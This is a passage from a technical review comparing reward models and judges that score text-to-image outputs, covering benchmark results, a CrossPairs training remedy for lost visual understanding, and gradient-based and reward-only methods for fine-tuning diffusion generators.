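*AlphaGRPO* replaces the general rating with specific questions, such as whether the tree partially hides the bench, so the judge works much like the question-based scorers. The other remedy is to compare images in pairs, which brings back the order bias but makes the judge choose. UnifiedReward's developers turned towards pairwise comparison for training generators after the model's closely bunched ratings had pushed one generator towards unnaturally dark images. In Pref-GRPO, UnifiedReward-Think compares every image for a prompt with every other, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

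## Which scorers agree better with human preferences

The lead of VLM reward models over CLIP-based scorers varies across published tests, and much of the difference depends on where the test pairs come from. In its developers' own tests, HPSv3, a VLM reward model, agreed with people more often than nearly every CLIP-based scorer, and by a wide margin on one test set. On a harder test that an outside group built from newer generators' images, HPSv3 was less than two points ahead of PickScore, a CLIP-based scorer from 2023, and the best general-purpose judges led both by more than ten points.

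### HPSv3's own tests

Ma and colleagues measured preference accuracy on the test sets of ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2, and on test pairs from their own dataset, HPDv3. The rows below are in order of accuracy on HPDv3.

| Scorer | ImageReward's pairs | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2's pairs | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, not fine-tuned | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
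| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| HPS | 61.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| MPS | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

On HPDv3, HPSv3 scored 11.3 points higher than the next scorer, and plain CLIP did slightly worse than chance. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, beat ImageReward, which uses it. HPDv3's annotators had instructions not to judge images only by how well they matched the prompt, so a scorer can predict some of their preferences from how the images look.

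HPSv3's lead was much smaller on Pick-a-Pic, where it beat PickScore by 2.3 points, and on HPSv2's pairs, where it beat MPS by 1.9. On ImageReward's pairs, the CLIP-based MPS scored slightly higher than HPSv3, although HPSv3 had trained on part of ImageReward's dataset.

Ma and colleagues also compared each scorer's ranking of eleven image generators with a human ranking, using images made for 12,000 prompts. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP. They report Kendall's τ as well, and (1 − τ) / 2 is the share of generator pairs that a scorer puts in the wrong order. That share is about 9% of the 55 pairs for HPSv3 (τ = 0.82), about 12% for HPSv2 (τ = 0.76) and 42% for CLIP (τ = 0.16). HPSv3 and HPSv2 therefore differ by only one or two pairs.

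HPSv2 is much worse than HPSv3 at picking the better of two images, but it ranks generators almost as well because averaging over thousands of images cancels most of the errors on single images. It is weaker at distinguishing strong generators, and gave identical scores to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev.

### Separating the model from the data

Ma and colleagues ran two experiments. The first compared different models trained on HPSv3's full mixture of data, and the second trained the 7-billion-parameter VLM on different datasets. The table also includes published scorers trained on the same older datasets, so the VLM can be compared with an older scorer on each one.

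| Training data | Model | ImageReward's pairs | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2's pairs | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3's mixture | CLIP-H | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| HPSv3's mixture | VLM, 2 billion | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3's mixture | VLM, 7 billion | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| Pick-a-Pic | CLIP-H (PickScore) | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic | VLM, 7 billion | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
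| HPSv2's | CLIP-H (HPSv2) | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv2's | VLM, 7 billion | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| ImageReward's | BLIP (ImageReward) | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| ImageReward's | VLM, 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |

When trained on Pick-a-Pic, CLIP and the VLM scored within a point of each other on every test. When trained on HPSv2's data, each scored higher on two tests. With ImageReward's data, the VLM scored higher on all four tests, by up to 6.5 points, but it was compared with BLIP, not the larger CLIP-H. The 7-billion-parameter VLM scored far above CLIP only with HPSv3's mixture. The 2-billion-parameter VLM beat CLIP on HPDv3 but scored 4.5 points below it on ImageReward's pairs.

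The 13.4-point gap between CLIP and the larger VLM on HPDv3 probably overstates the VLM's advantage, because the retrained CLIP did poorly on Pick-a-Pic and scored lower on HPDv3 than PickScore and HPSv2, which were not trained on the new comparisons.

A VLM may not be necessary either. *DiT-Reward* applied HPSv3's training recipe to the network inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator with about 8 billion parameters. The resulting scorer reached 77.6% on HPDv3, 85.6% on HPSv2's pairs and 67.0% on ImageReward's, each slightly above HPSv3. Like the VLM, this network is large and processes the words and the picture together, and these may be the properties that matter.

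### The ceiling set by disagreement

A scorer's best possible accuracy depends on how much people agree. Suppose 75% of people prefer image A to image B. A scorer that picks A matches the choice of a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, and no scorer can do better. If every pair in a test splits people this way, and each label comes from one person, the best possible accuracy is 75%.

Majority votes can raise the ceiling, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If every pair splits people 75 to 25, the ceiling is 75% for single-person labels but about 95% for the majority vote of nine annotators. If instead everyone agrees on half the pairs and people split evenly on the other half, the ceiling is 75% for both kinds of label, because the vote on an evenly split pair is a coin flip however many people take part.

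Average agreement on HPDv3 was 76.5%, almost the same as HPSv3's accuracy of 76.9%. The highest possible accuracy could be well above 76.5%, because between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. A later version, *HPSv3++*, reached 86.7%.

Scorers seem more likely to have reached a real ceiling on ImageReward's test set. Two of its annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time. ImageReward got 65.1% in 2023, and the best scorers since then, CLIP-based or not, have reached only 65.7% to 67.5%. MPS's 0.7-point lead over HPSv3 falls within this narrow range, so it is weak evidence that MPS is the better scorer.

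A scorer can also predict human preferences better than a person can, as PickScore did on Pick-a-Pic. One person judges by their own taste, while a scorer trained on hundreds of thousands of choices learns something closer to the average taste.

### Why a home test favours its builder

When training and test pairs come from the same collection, a scorer can do well by learning patterns specific to that collection, such as which generators people prefer. Suppose annotators choose FLUX.1-dev over Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 90% of pairs. A scorer that recognises the look of each generator and always picks FLUX.1-dev will match the annotators on 90% of those pairs without judging the quality of either image. In HPDv3, 15 generators supplied test images, and 13 of them also supplied training images. The other two, CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, supplied only 400 images each.

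The test labels also came from the same annotation process as the training labels, with the same instructions about how to weigh beauty against accuracy. The three older test sets were not independent of HPSv3's training data either, which included other pairs from the same datasets. Seven of the 11 generators in the ranking experiment had supplied training images.

Independent tests of HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic have produced scores below the original 72.8%. *DiT-Reward* reports 65.1% for the released model under PickScore's official rules, and Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) report 67.3% in *AutoRubric-T2I*. Both are below PickScore's 70.5%. Part of the gap may come from PickScore's rules for ties, since a score head almost never produces one. Even so, the CLIP-based scorer appears to be at least as good as HPSv3 on PickScore's own benchmark.

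### MJ-Bench

Tests by people who did not build the scorers give a fairer comparison. For images, *Omni-Reward* (2025) lists MJ-Bench and the preference labels from GenAI Arena.

For *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) wanted image pairs with a checkable reason for preferring one image, such as a wrong count in the other. To test prompt match, they had a VLM select pairs from three public datasets and people verify them. To test image quality, they damaged good images, for example by adding blur or by masking a hand and having a model redraw it badly.

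The team counted a pair as a tie if a scorer's two scores differed by less than a set margin. They reported accuracy both without ties and with ties counted as mistakes. The table gives the results for prompt match. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2, and GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini Ultra are proprietary judges from that time.

| Scorer or judge | Ties left out | Ties counted as mistakes |
|---|---|---|
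| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4V | 67.0% | 66.1% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 50.9% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CLIPScore | 59.5% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 50.8% | 22.0% |

HPSv2.1 drops from first place to well behind the proprietary judges when ties count as mistakes. Its two figures imply that it tied on about a third of the pairs. Leaving out ties makes a scorer look better, since the tied pairs are often the hard ones. Counting them as mistakes is harsh on a scorer whose scores lie close together, because the testers choose the margin that defines a tie and the scorer still ranks the two images.

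Open VLMs were poor judges in 2024. The LLaVA models were 50.8% to 62.7% accurate on prompt match, excluding ties, and InternVL-Chat's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 34.8% when the better image came second instead of first. Chen and colleagues concluded that small CLIP-based scorers judged prompt match and image quality better than open VLMs, while VLMs did better on safety and bias. When comparing a safe image with an unsafe one, HPSv2.1 and PickScore chose the safe one only about 42% of the time, excluding ties, while GPT-4o always did.

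Chen and colleagues then used feedback from six of the judges to fine-tune copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had people rank the results from 1 (best) to 6. On prompt match, the copy trained with HPSv2.1 had the best average rank, 2.35, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4o and 3.05 for the open InternVL-Chat.

The VLM reward models that followed improved little on this test. *HPSv3++* reports 69.0% on prompt match for HPSv3 and 69.8% for its own model, about the same as HPSv2.1's 70.1%. The two newer models did better on image quality, with 97.6% and 98.7% against HPSv2.1's 93.5%. These numbers come from two papers, but their figures for the original CLIP and for ImageReward differ by about a percentage point at most, so the papers probably used similar testing rules.

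### Newer images and harder prompts

The most demanding neutral test is the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Hu also led the work on TIFA, which is not among the scorers tested. The images come from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the prompts come from five existing benchmarks. The team built the test in three steps:

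1. Nine VLMs judged every pair in both orders. The team dropped pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed, as too easy to separate good judges from weak ones.
2. Three professional annotators compared the images in each remaining pair.
3. The team dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, and kept 1,000, about half of what the annotators had labelled.

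Human agreement on the final pairs was 95.3%. This reflects the selection as much as the annotators, because the third step removes disagreement. According to the 2026 supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, reviewers at the annotation company also checked cases of disagreement and corrected some of the judgments. Still, with agreement this high, label noise cannot explain a score of 60%.

The next table shows results on this test and on the GenAI Arena votes. The newest figures are from *RubricRM*, published in August 2026. Others come from the scorers' own developers or from Hu and colleagues, so small differences between rows mean little.

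| Scorer or judge | Type | GenAI Arena | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP-based | | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP-based | | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-based | | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | Question-based | | 58.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP-based | 70.0% | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | VLM reward model | 76.0% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | VLM reward model | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| HPSv3++ | VLM reward model | 76.3% | |
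| RubricRM, 9 billion | VLM reward model | 74.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Judge | | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | Judge | | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge | 73.9% | 74.4% |

On the GenAI Arena labels, the trained scorer PickScore beats GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best trained models are slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, PickScore, UnifiedReward and HPSv3 all score between 58% and 61%. With 1,000 pairs, scores in this range typically vary by about 1.5 points in either direction by chance, so these results don't show which of the three is best. The best judges score more than 10 points higher, far more than chance would explain.

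Hu and colleagues think the trained scorers lag because they learned from older generators' images. The prompts may also be a cause, because difficult prompts require visual understanding. Su and colleagues found that HPSv3 had lost some of its base model's visual understanding, measured with one image and two prompts. Preference training still helps on this test, where UnifiedReward scores 9.4 points higher than the VLM it started from and PickScore scores 7.6 points higher than CLIPScore.

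RubricRM is the exception among the trained models. It was trained on only 31,835 image pairs, with rubrics and scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro, its closest competitor, had written to fit the human choice. The test may also slightly favor RubricRM, because the EvalMuse collection supplied some of its training pairs and the prompts for 390 of the 1,000 test pairs. Hu and colleagues took prompts only from the test splits of their sources, which should prevent exact repeats.

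*RubricRM* also reports results on GenAI-Bench-Verified, a later version of the GenAI Arena test. All four models with scores on both tests scored 10 to 11 points higher on the later version, where RubricRM reached 84.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.8%. We would expect a similar rise for every model if the original labels contained many doubtful votes, because such votes lower the highest score any model can reach.

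Kao and colleagues show the home advantage most directly, because they tested the same scorers on both kinds of data.

| Scorer or judge | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 74.0% | 67.3% | 59.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 65.8% | 68.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, as judge | 65.6% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

HPSv3 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 8.4 points on its own test, HPDv3, but trails it by 11.4 on the neutral test. A developer who saw only the HPDv3 results would choose the wrong scorer for judging new generators. Relying only on the neutral test could also lead to the wrong choice, because a general-purpose judge may not share the tastes of the people whose choices matter to the developer.

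Kao and colleagues propose fitting a strong VLM judge to human preferences without training it. A VLM explains why people preferred one image in each of 256 pairs and turns the explanations into general rules. The judge then rates images against each rule, and a regression keeps the rules that best predict the human choices and gives each a weight. New rules come from the pairs that the current rules get wrong. Kao and colleagues report that the resulting scorer beats the trained reward models on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

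### Two images from the same generator

Even the best judges agree with people less often when both images come from the same generator. On the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one, while Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 71.0% and 59.1%. Taking the majority of nine verdicts on each pair raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini judges by only about one point across the benchmark's four tasks, and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models.

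Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both compare images from a single generator, while HPDv3's annotated pairs compare images from different generators. *HPSv3++* therefore collected pairs made only by Qwen-Image. HPSv3 picked the preferred image in 74.5% of these pairs on aesthetics and 73.3% on prompt match. Both figures are probably too high, because each pair consists of the best and worst of six images, and *HPSv3++* discarded a human label when HPSv3 and a VLM judge both disagreed with it.

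Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a judge is for selecting outputs. Hu and colleagues had seven general-purpose judges each choose the best of eight outputs, and the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen outputs was above 0.8 on every task. With GPT-5 choosing, FLUX's score on the VQAScore team's GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%. The experiment did not include CLIP-based scorers or trained reward models.

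## Whether scorers can check an image against its prompt

People may prefer one picture to another because it follows the prompt better or because it looks better, so preference accuracy doesn't show how well a scorer checks an image against its prompt. Su and colleagues tested this ability separately by giving each scorer one image and two prompts, only one of which describes the image correctly. A scorer passes if it gives that prompt the higher score. Both scores are for the same image, so how good it looks can't decide the result. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

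### One image, two prompts

Su and colleagues took the prompts from eight existing tests of visual understanding, using the right answer as one prompt and a wrong answer as the other. Winoground's captions differ only in word order. SugarCrepe supplies three tests, in which the wrong caption adds an object or attribute, replaces one, or swaps attributes between objects. CV-Bench supplies one test of spatial relations and one of counting. What'sUp tests positions, such as whether one object is above another, and CountBench tests counts up to ten.

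The table's first column of figures shows accuracy on ImageReward's human preference pairs, the second shows the average over the eight visual tests, and the rest show results on five of those tests.

| Scorer | Preferences | Visual average | Winoground | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) | Relations (CV-Bench) | Positions (What'sUp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 82.6% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
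| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 55.6% | 63.4% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 73.8% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 56.2% | 79.9% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 59.5% | 71.8% | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 63.4% | 66.0% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
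| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 70.5% | 85.9% | 89.2% | 97.0% |

CLIP and the three older scorers were close to guessing on relations, positions and one of the two counting tests. They did much better when the wrong caption mentioned something that wasn't in the picture. ImageReward got 96.1% on SugarCrepe's added details, a test that mostly requires recognising objects. PickScore and HPSv2 averaged 4.4 and 1.9 points below CLIP, respectively, so preference training also seems to have weakened this skill in CLIP.

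HPSv3 was far better than these scorers on relations and positions, but it had the lowest score of all on SugarCrepe's added details (79.9%, against 89.9% for CLIP). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored by its probability of "Yes", averaged 12.9 points more than HPSv3 on the visual tests, but HPSv3 agreed with human preferences 10.2 points more often. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training taught the VLM what people like and weakened its understanding of images.

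### Which model HPSv3 started from

The size of that loss is uncertain, because Su and colleagues appear to have compared HPSv3 with the wrong base model. They name Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues, who released HPSv3, name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, and their published training settings load that model. The mix-up may come from the HPSv3 release page, whose header lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that takes no images.

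Some of the 12.9 points may therefore reflect progress between two generations of Qwen models. In *FewMMBench* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 78.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 82.0 over nine other tasks, which gives a rough idea of the difference. The difference could be larger for positions. In *SpaRE*, Ogezi and Shi (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on questions about spatial relations and report gains of up to 49% on part of What'sUp, so at least one of the two models must have started well below the 97.0% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached in the table. Some of the 10.2-point gain in preference accuracy may also reflect progress between the two generations.

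Su and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence, because they tested the same VLM before and after training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-2B, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, on ImageReward's preference pairs. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its visual average fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The visual average of SmolVLM2, a VLM of similar size from another developer, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%, while its preference accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 58.4%. These results are good evidence that small VLMs lose about 7 points. Measuring the loss for HPSv3 would require testing Qwen2-VL-7B.

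### Three remedies that failed

Su and colleagues used Qwen3-2B to try three known ways to teach a model a new task without losing its old skills. Their standard training run changed only the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its parameters, and added a score head.

Su and colleagues tried to limit the loss of visual skill by changing the model less. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank limits how many independent directions it can change. They tried ranks of 8 and 2, and in another run trained only the last four layers. All three runs did slightly better on the visual tests than the standard run but had lower preference accuracy, and none came close to the original model's visual skill. Checkpoints from early in training were even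 worse on the visual tests, so stopping sooner would not have helped.

Another was to merge the fine-tuned model with the original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original + λ × fine-tuned.

At λ = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two models' weights. On other tasks, such averages sometimes keep both the old skills and the new ones. Here, preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, with no merging. At intermediate values, visual accuracy was below a straight line between the two unmerged models. It was especially poor at small λ, where the merged model is nearly the same as the original model.

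The third remedy was to fine-tune the probability of "Yes" instead of adding a score head. This kept more of the visual skill but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points.

Su and colleagues describe the loss of this skill as catastrophic forgetting, meaning that training on the new task overwrote it. The score head may be part of the cause. It starts from random weights and learns only from preferences, so the network might still represent the number of apples while the head doesn't use it. This would explain why a model with nearly original weights did badly when scored through the head, and why a model without a score head did well. The scorer checks prompts equally badly either way, but if the information is still there, a modest amount of the right training data should restore much of the skill.

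### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues' own remedy, CrossPairs, turns their test into training data. Where an ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two images, a CrossPair has one image and two prompts, a correct one and an incorrect one. They made 37,444 of them from five public datasets, without any new human labels:

- **CLEVR** contains computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The wrong prompt swaps attributes between objects.
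- **SpatialSense and VSR** contain photographs with statements about position. The wrong prompt reverses the relation, such as "left" to "right".
- **TallyQA** contains photographs with counting questions. The wrong prompt is off by one.
- **ColorSwap** contains pairs of generated images whose captions exchange two colours, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". The wrong prompt is the other image's caption.

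These pairs made up 24% of the training set, and the rest were 119,765 of ImageReward's preference pairs. The same score head and Bradley-Terry loss handle both kinds of pair.

The reason for sharing the image is easiest to see by splitting the score r into two parts. For an image x and a prompt c,

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c),

where a(x) is the image's average score over many prompts, which captures qualities such as beauty, and m(x, c) is whatever depends on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores. For an ordinary pair, with images x₁ and x₂, that difference is

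[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)].

The gradient of the loss is the gradient of this difference multiplied by −(1 − P), where P is the probability the scorer gave to the correct choice. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising a(x₁), the score for the preferred image's looks, without improving m at all. For a CrossPair, a(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the difference is just

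m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂).

The image-only part cancels, and so does its gradient.

Suppose a scorer can't count, and people prefer an image of three apples, which the prompt asked for, to an uglier image of four. If the image-only score a is 1.2 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, and the prompt-match score m is 0.1 for both, the total scores differ by 1.0. The scorer gives the right choice a probability of 0.73, with a loss of 0.31, although the number of apples did not affect its scores. If the first image is instead scored with the prompts "three apples" and "four apples", both a and m are the same for each prompt, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training can lower this loss only by making the scorer score the image higher with "three apples" than with "four apples".

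A scorer can learn to pick the correct prompt for an image by counting, or by learning which prompts tend to be correct whatever the picture shows, for example because small numbers are more common in the data. Comparing two prompts on the same image doesn't remove this shortcut, because the part of the score that depends only on the prompt can still differ between them. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026), six VLMs chose among three statements about a part and a whole, where a wrong option might say that the pants are wearing the man. They still got 66% to 95% right when a plain gray image replaced the picture. The shortcut doesn't work on Winoground, where each caption is correct for one image and wrong for the other, yet preference training lowered Qwen3-2B's accuracy there by 9.1 points. Guessing from the text therefore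 doesn't fully explain the loss of visual skill.

### How much CrossPairs restored

| Qwen3-2B | Preferences | Visual average | Winoground | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) | Relations (CV-Bench) | Positions (What'sUp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 60.4% | 82.8% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
| Trained on preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% | 66.8% | 59.0% | 82.9% | 78.9% | 73.2% |
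| Trained on preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 90.2% | 74.5% | 92.2% |

Adding CrossPairs brought the visual average back to the original model's level without lowering preference accuracy, but the recovery was uneven. Counting accuracy rose above the original model's, Winoground recovered only about half of its loss, and accuracy on CV-Bench's relations fell further, even though two of the five added datasets are about position. For SmolVLM2, CrossPairs recovered 4.2 of the 6.7 points lost.

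Chodavarapu found similar unevenness after fine-tuning three other VLMs on questions whose wrong answers were close to the right ones. Accuracy on CV-Bench's relation questions rose by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points, but no model gained more than about 3 points on true-or-false statements about positions. This kind of training can improve a model's score on one spatial test without giving it a general understanding of space.

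Su and colleagues also tested whether the format of the pairs matters. They trained Qwen3-2B on the same five datasets as ordinary questions with written answers, alongside the preference pairs. The model reached 82.2% on the visual average and 65.2% on preferences, so the extra data accounts for over half of the recovery and the shared-image format for the rest.

The visual tests have the same structure as CrossPairs, which could inflate the results of a scorer trained on it. MJ-Bench is a more independent check because its pairs share a prompt instead of an image. Training on CrossPairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench's prompt-match pairs from 62.4% to 68.0%. The gain was largest on counting (8.9 points), but accuracy also rose 6.9 points on actions, which none of the added datasets cover. The 68.0% is still slightly below the 70.1% that the CLIP-based HPSv2.1 got in the benchmark's original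 paper with ties left out, though the two tests may have treated ties differently. A scorer can apparently do fairly well on MJ-Bench even if it judges spatial relations poorly.

### Effects on generated images

Su and colleagues then used the scorer to choose images for GenEval's prompts. The table shows the share of correct images when each scorer picked the best of 50.

| Scorer | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
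|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| PickScore | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| CLIP | 57.3% | 75.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.2% | 74.9% |
| VQAScore | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| HPSv3 | 62.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-2B with CrossPairs | 64.5% | 78.1% |

The scorer trained with CrossPairs led the next best by 2.1 and 2.4 points. Its average lead over all seven other scorers is close to the paper's headline gain of 4.0%. With 4 or 8 candidates, its lead was about a point or less, which is within the variation between random draws. The scorer also led on a third generator, SANA, but was about level with HPSv3 on a fourth, Bagel.

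Scores on the visual tests are only loosely related to these results. CLIP, which was close to guessing on relations, came second on FLUX.1-Schnell, perhaps partly because GenEval itself uses CLIP to classify colours. The Qwen3-2B scorer trained without CrossPairs was only slightly worse at choosing images than the one trained with CrossPairs, and with some generators it was no worse, so much of the full scorer's lead may come from its newer VLM.

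CrossPairs made a much larger difference when the scorer supplied the reward for training. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic with DiffusionNFT, a method that needs only the reward values. With the preference-only scorer as the reward, the generator's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at the tenth training step to about 39% at the fiftieth. With the CrossPairs scorer, accuracy rose to 61.5%. The average gain over other scorers was 5.5% across Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the generator trained with the CrossPairs scorer had the highest average over colours, spatial relations and counts.

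A scorer's blind spots probably matter more in training than in best-of-n selection, because training adapts the generator to the score, while selection only chooses among the original generator's images. In one example, the prompt was for a flat vector logo on a white background, and the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black.

The gains in training may be smaller in normal use. Su and colleagues ran the generator with only 10 denoising steps and without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, so it started from unusually poor images. They used the LAION aesthetic predictor to check that the images still looked good, and its average scores were nearly equal for the two versions of the scorer (6.42 for both on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium). They did not report a human vote. They also did not test how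 many CrossPairs a larger preference dataset would need, such as HPSv3's, which has about 13 times as many preference pairs as the one they used.

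## Training a generator with gradients or with rewards alone

Su and colleagues trained generators using only the scores from their scorer. A developer can also pass gradients from the scorer back into the generator, as Xu and colleagues did with ImageReward. Training from scores alone works with any scorer, but a gradient carries far more information about each image. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the score is one number, while the gradient shows whether raising each of about 786,000 colour values would raise the score.

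### From the score back to the denoising steps

A diffusion generator starts from random noise and cleans it up over perhaps 40 or 50 steps, each of which is a full pass through the same large network. Stable Diffusion does this on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Reward backpropagation runs through the same chain in reverse:

1. The scorer's gradient shows how the score changes with each pixel.
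2. The decoder converts this into a gradient for the finished latent.
3. Each denoising step converts the gradient for its output into a gradient for its input, and so hands it on to the step before.

At every step, the computer also works out how the network's weights θ affected the latent x_t that the step produced. All steps use the same weights, so their contributions add up:

gradient for the weights = Σ_t (∂score/∂x_t) × (∂x_t/∂θ).

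Backpropagating through a chain of steps takes a lot of memory, because the computer must keep the network's intermediate values from each step until the backward pass reaches it. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 gigabytes for a single step, so fifty chained steps would need about 1 terabyte. Training only a LoRA correction halved this to about 500 gigabytes. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores a few of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed, reduced it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

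ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues used with ImageReward, avoids the problem by sending the gradient through only one step. At any point in the chain, the network can estimate the finished image. Xu and colleagues scored these estimates along a 40-step chain and found that they all scored poorly for the first 15 steps, while after about 30 good images were clearly distinguishable from bad ones. ReFL therefore picks a random step among the last ten, runs the chain up to that point without storing anything, takes that step with gradients switched on, and scores the estimate. Always using the last step made training unstable. Xu and colleagues also added the generator's original training loss to keep the generator from overfitting to the scorer.

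DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) scores the finished image instead of an estimate of it. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) first sent the gradient through all 50 steps, then through only the last few. Using fewer steps made the model learn faster, even per training step, because the gradients grew out of control as they passed through more steps. Using only the last step was the most compute-efficient, which conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found. It also changed more than the image's final details, because every step uses the same weights and an adjustment learned at the last step affects the earlier ones too.

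In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues keep the long chain but choose at random, for each update, how many steps the gradient passes through. Using all 50 steps every time made the generator collapse within two epochs, after which it drew the same image for every prompt. They wanted to include the early steps because these determine what the picture contains, while the late ones determine fine detail. Clark and colleagues tested chain length mainly with the aesthetic predictor and HPSv2, which respond strongly to how an image looks, so a short chain may lose more when the reward depends on counts or positions.

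CLIP-based scorers suit all three methods because they are differentiable and small. One variant of DRaFT makes two slightly noisy copies of the finished image, denoises and scores both, and combines the gradients. The extra passes through the generator and scorer added only about 10% to the computation and made learning about twice as fast.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Some rewards have no gradient. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) wanted to train Stable Diffusion to produce pictures with small file sizes, which the usual compression software returns as a plain number. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), treats generation as a series of decisions. Each decision produces the next, slightly cleaner latent from the prompt, the step number and the current noisy latent, and the only reward comes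 at the end.

This works because the usual diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step. The network predicts an average for the next latent, and the sampler draws the latent from a Gaussian distribution around it, so the probability of the draw is easy to calculate. DDPO then makes the draws that led to high-scoring images more likely:

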